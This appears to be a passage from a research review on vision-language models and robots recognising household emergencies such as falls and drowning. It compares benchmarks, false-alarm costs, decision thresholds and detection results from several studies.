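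The closest work on drowning is *Robotic Classification of Divers' Swimming States using Visual Pose Keypoints as IMUs* (2025), in which an underwater robot tracks a diver's joints to detect when the diver suddenly stops swimming. The system doesn't use a vision-language model, but it relies on a change over time, so a still image may not be enough to recognize the emergency. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) reports that most of the models it tested struggled to label images of child abuse. The models were choosing between types of harmful content, and the test did not compare calm and threatening settings.

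*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang et al., 2026) tested a wider range of everyday situations on video, with assistants that had to decide for themselves when to speak. In 290 of the 400 videos, the assistant had to offer help or information, and in the other 110 it had to stay silent. The best of 12 systems handled 4.48 per cent of the 290 videos without any mistake, compared with 53.1 per cent for people. Gemini 3.8 Live correctly answered 78.25 per cent of multiple-choice questions about what to say, but when it had to speak unprompted, it made only 3.42 per cent of the required interventions correctly and on time. Most of these interventions were routine, such as reporting a count, so the scores don't measure missed distress alone. But they suggest that scores on the perception questions in SSU-Bench overstate what a model would notice on its own.

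### The costs of each error

In a cohort of people over 90 that Junca and Junca cite, about 80 per cent of those who fell could not get up without help after at least one fall. Three in ten lay on the floor for an hour or more. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that lying there that long significantly increases the risk of death within a year. A false alarm usually does far less harm. Choi and colleagues estimate the cost at $1,000 to $2,500 when firefighters respond to what turns out to be a fireplace video, as happened in New York and Seoul in 2023.

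Decision theory turns these costs into a threshold. If a correct decision costs nothing, an alarm is worthwhile when

P(emergency) > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a fall is 200 times as bad as playing a needless "Are you okay?" over a loudspeaker, the monitor should play the question whenever the probability of a fall exceeds about 0.5 per cent. If the alarm sends an ambulance and a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9 per cent. A monitor can therefore be much more sensitive when its first response does little harm if there was no fall. Senecta's prototype starts with a spoken question for every fall it reports.

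The formula treats each alarm separately, but people judge a monitor by all of its alarms. Junca and Junca write that a household will switch off a system that interrupts it twice a day, and a system that is off misses every fall. They compared Gemini with two conventional fall detectors in the same bedroom:

| System | Visible staged falls recognised | Ordinary clips called falls | False alarms per day |
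|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, original prompt | 4 of 9 | 0 of 395 | 0 (upper bound 1.2) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without the sentence about going out of view | 9 of 9 | 0 of 73 | 0 (upper bound about 6) |
| Classifier trained on laboratory falls | 6 of 9 | 45 of 395 | 14.2 |
| Hand-written rule | 7 of 9 | 76 of 395 | 23.9 |

The upper bound of about 6 assumes that the 73 clips cover a proportional share of the 76 hours of ordinary life. The shorter prompt looks like the best choice, but nine falls and one bedroom are too few to confirm this. In a care home, staff have to deal with the false alerts. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) notes that repeated false alerts add to the work of reviewing alerts, and that a detector may report a new fall when someone is still on the floor from an earlier one.

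In Omni-Life, JoyAI made 20 per cent of the required interventions, the most of any system, but it spoke at some point in all 110 videos that called for silence. Gander stayed silent in 99 per cent of those videos but made only 1 per cent of the required interventions.

A robot can check on someone in person, so a false alarm does less harm. *HomeEmergency* (2025) tells a vision-language model that a user on the floor may have fallen and that the robot must check on them. This instruction avoids the error in the 22 clips from Senecta's bedroom, but the robot will also disturb people who are exercising or playing with a child.

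Robots can also cause the emergency, and then there is little time to ask. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the deadline for a warning at 200 milliseconds before harm becomes unavoidable. Their proposed system uses a small model to classify each video frame as safe, uncertain or dangerous. The system stops the robot immediately if a frame is classified as dangerous and consults a larger model only in uncertain cases. They found that current models often miss critical objects. But all 438 of their videos contain a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would stop a robot for no reason. A needless stop can be harmful if the robot is supporting a person or holding a hot pan.

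A robot may detect danger and still not avoid it. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) showed videos of household accidents to three models that control robot arms. Activity in the parts that process images and language changed sharply when the harm became visible, although much of this change was a response to movement in the picture. In most tests, the arm's first movement was still towards the danger. The only instruction was "complete the household task", and the researchers did not compare these movements with those in calm scenes, so the arms may have been reaching for the nearest object.
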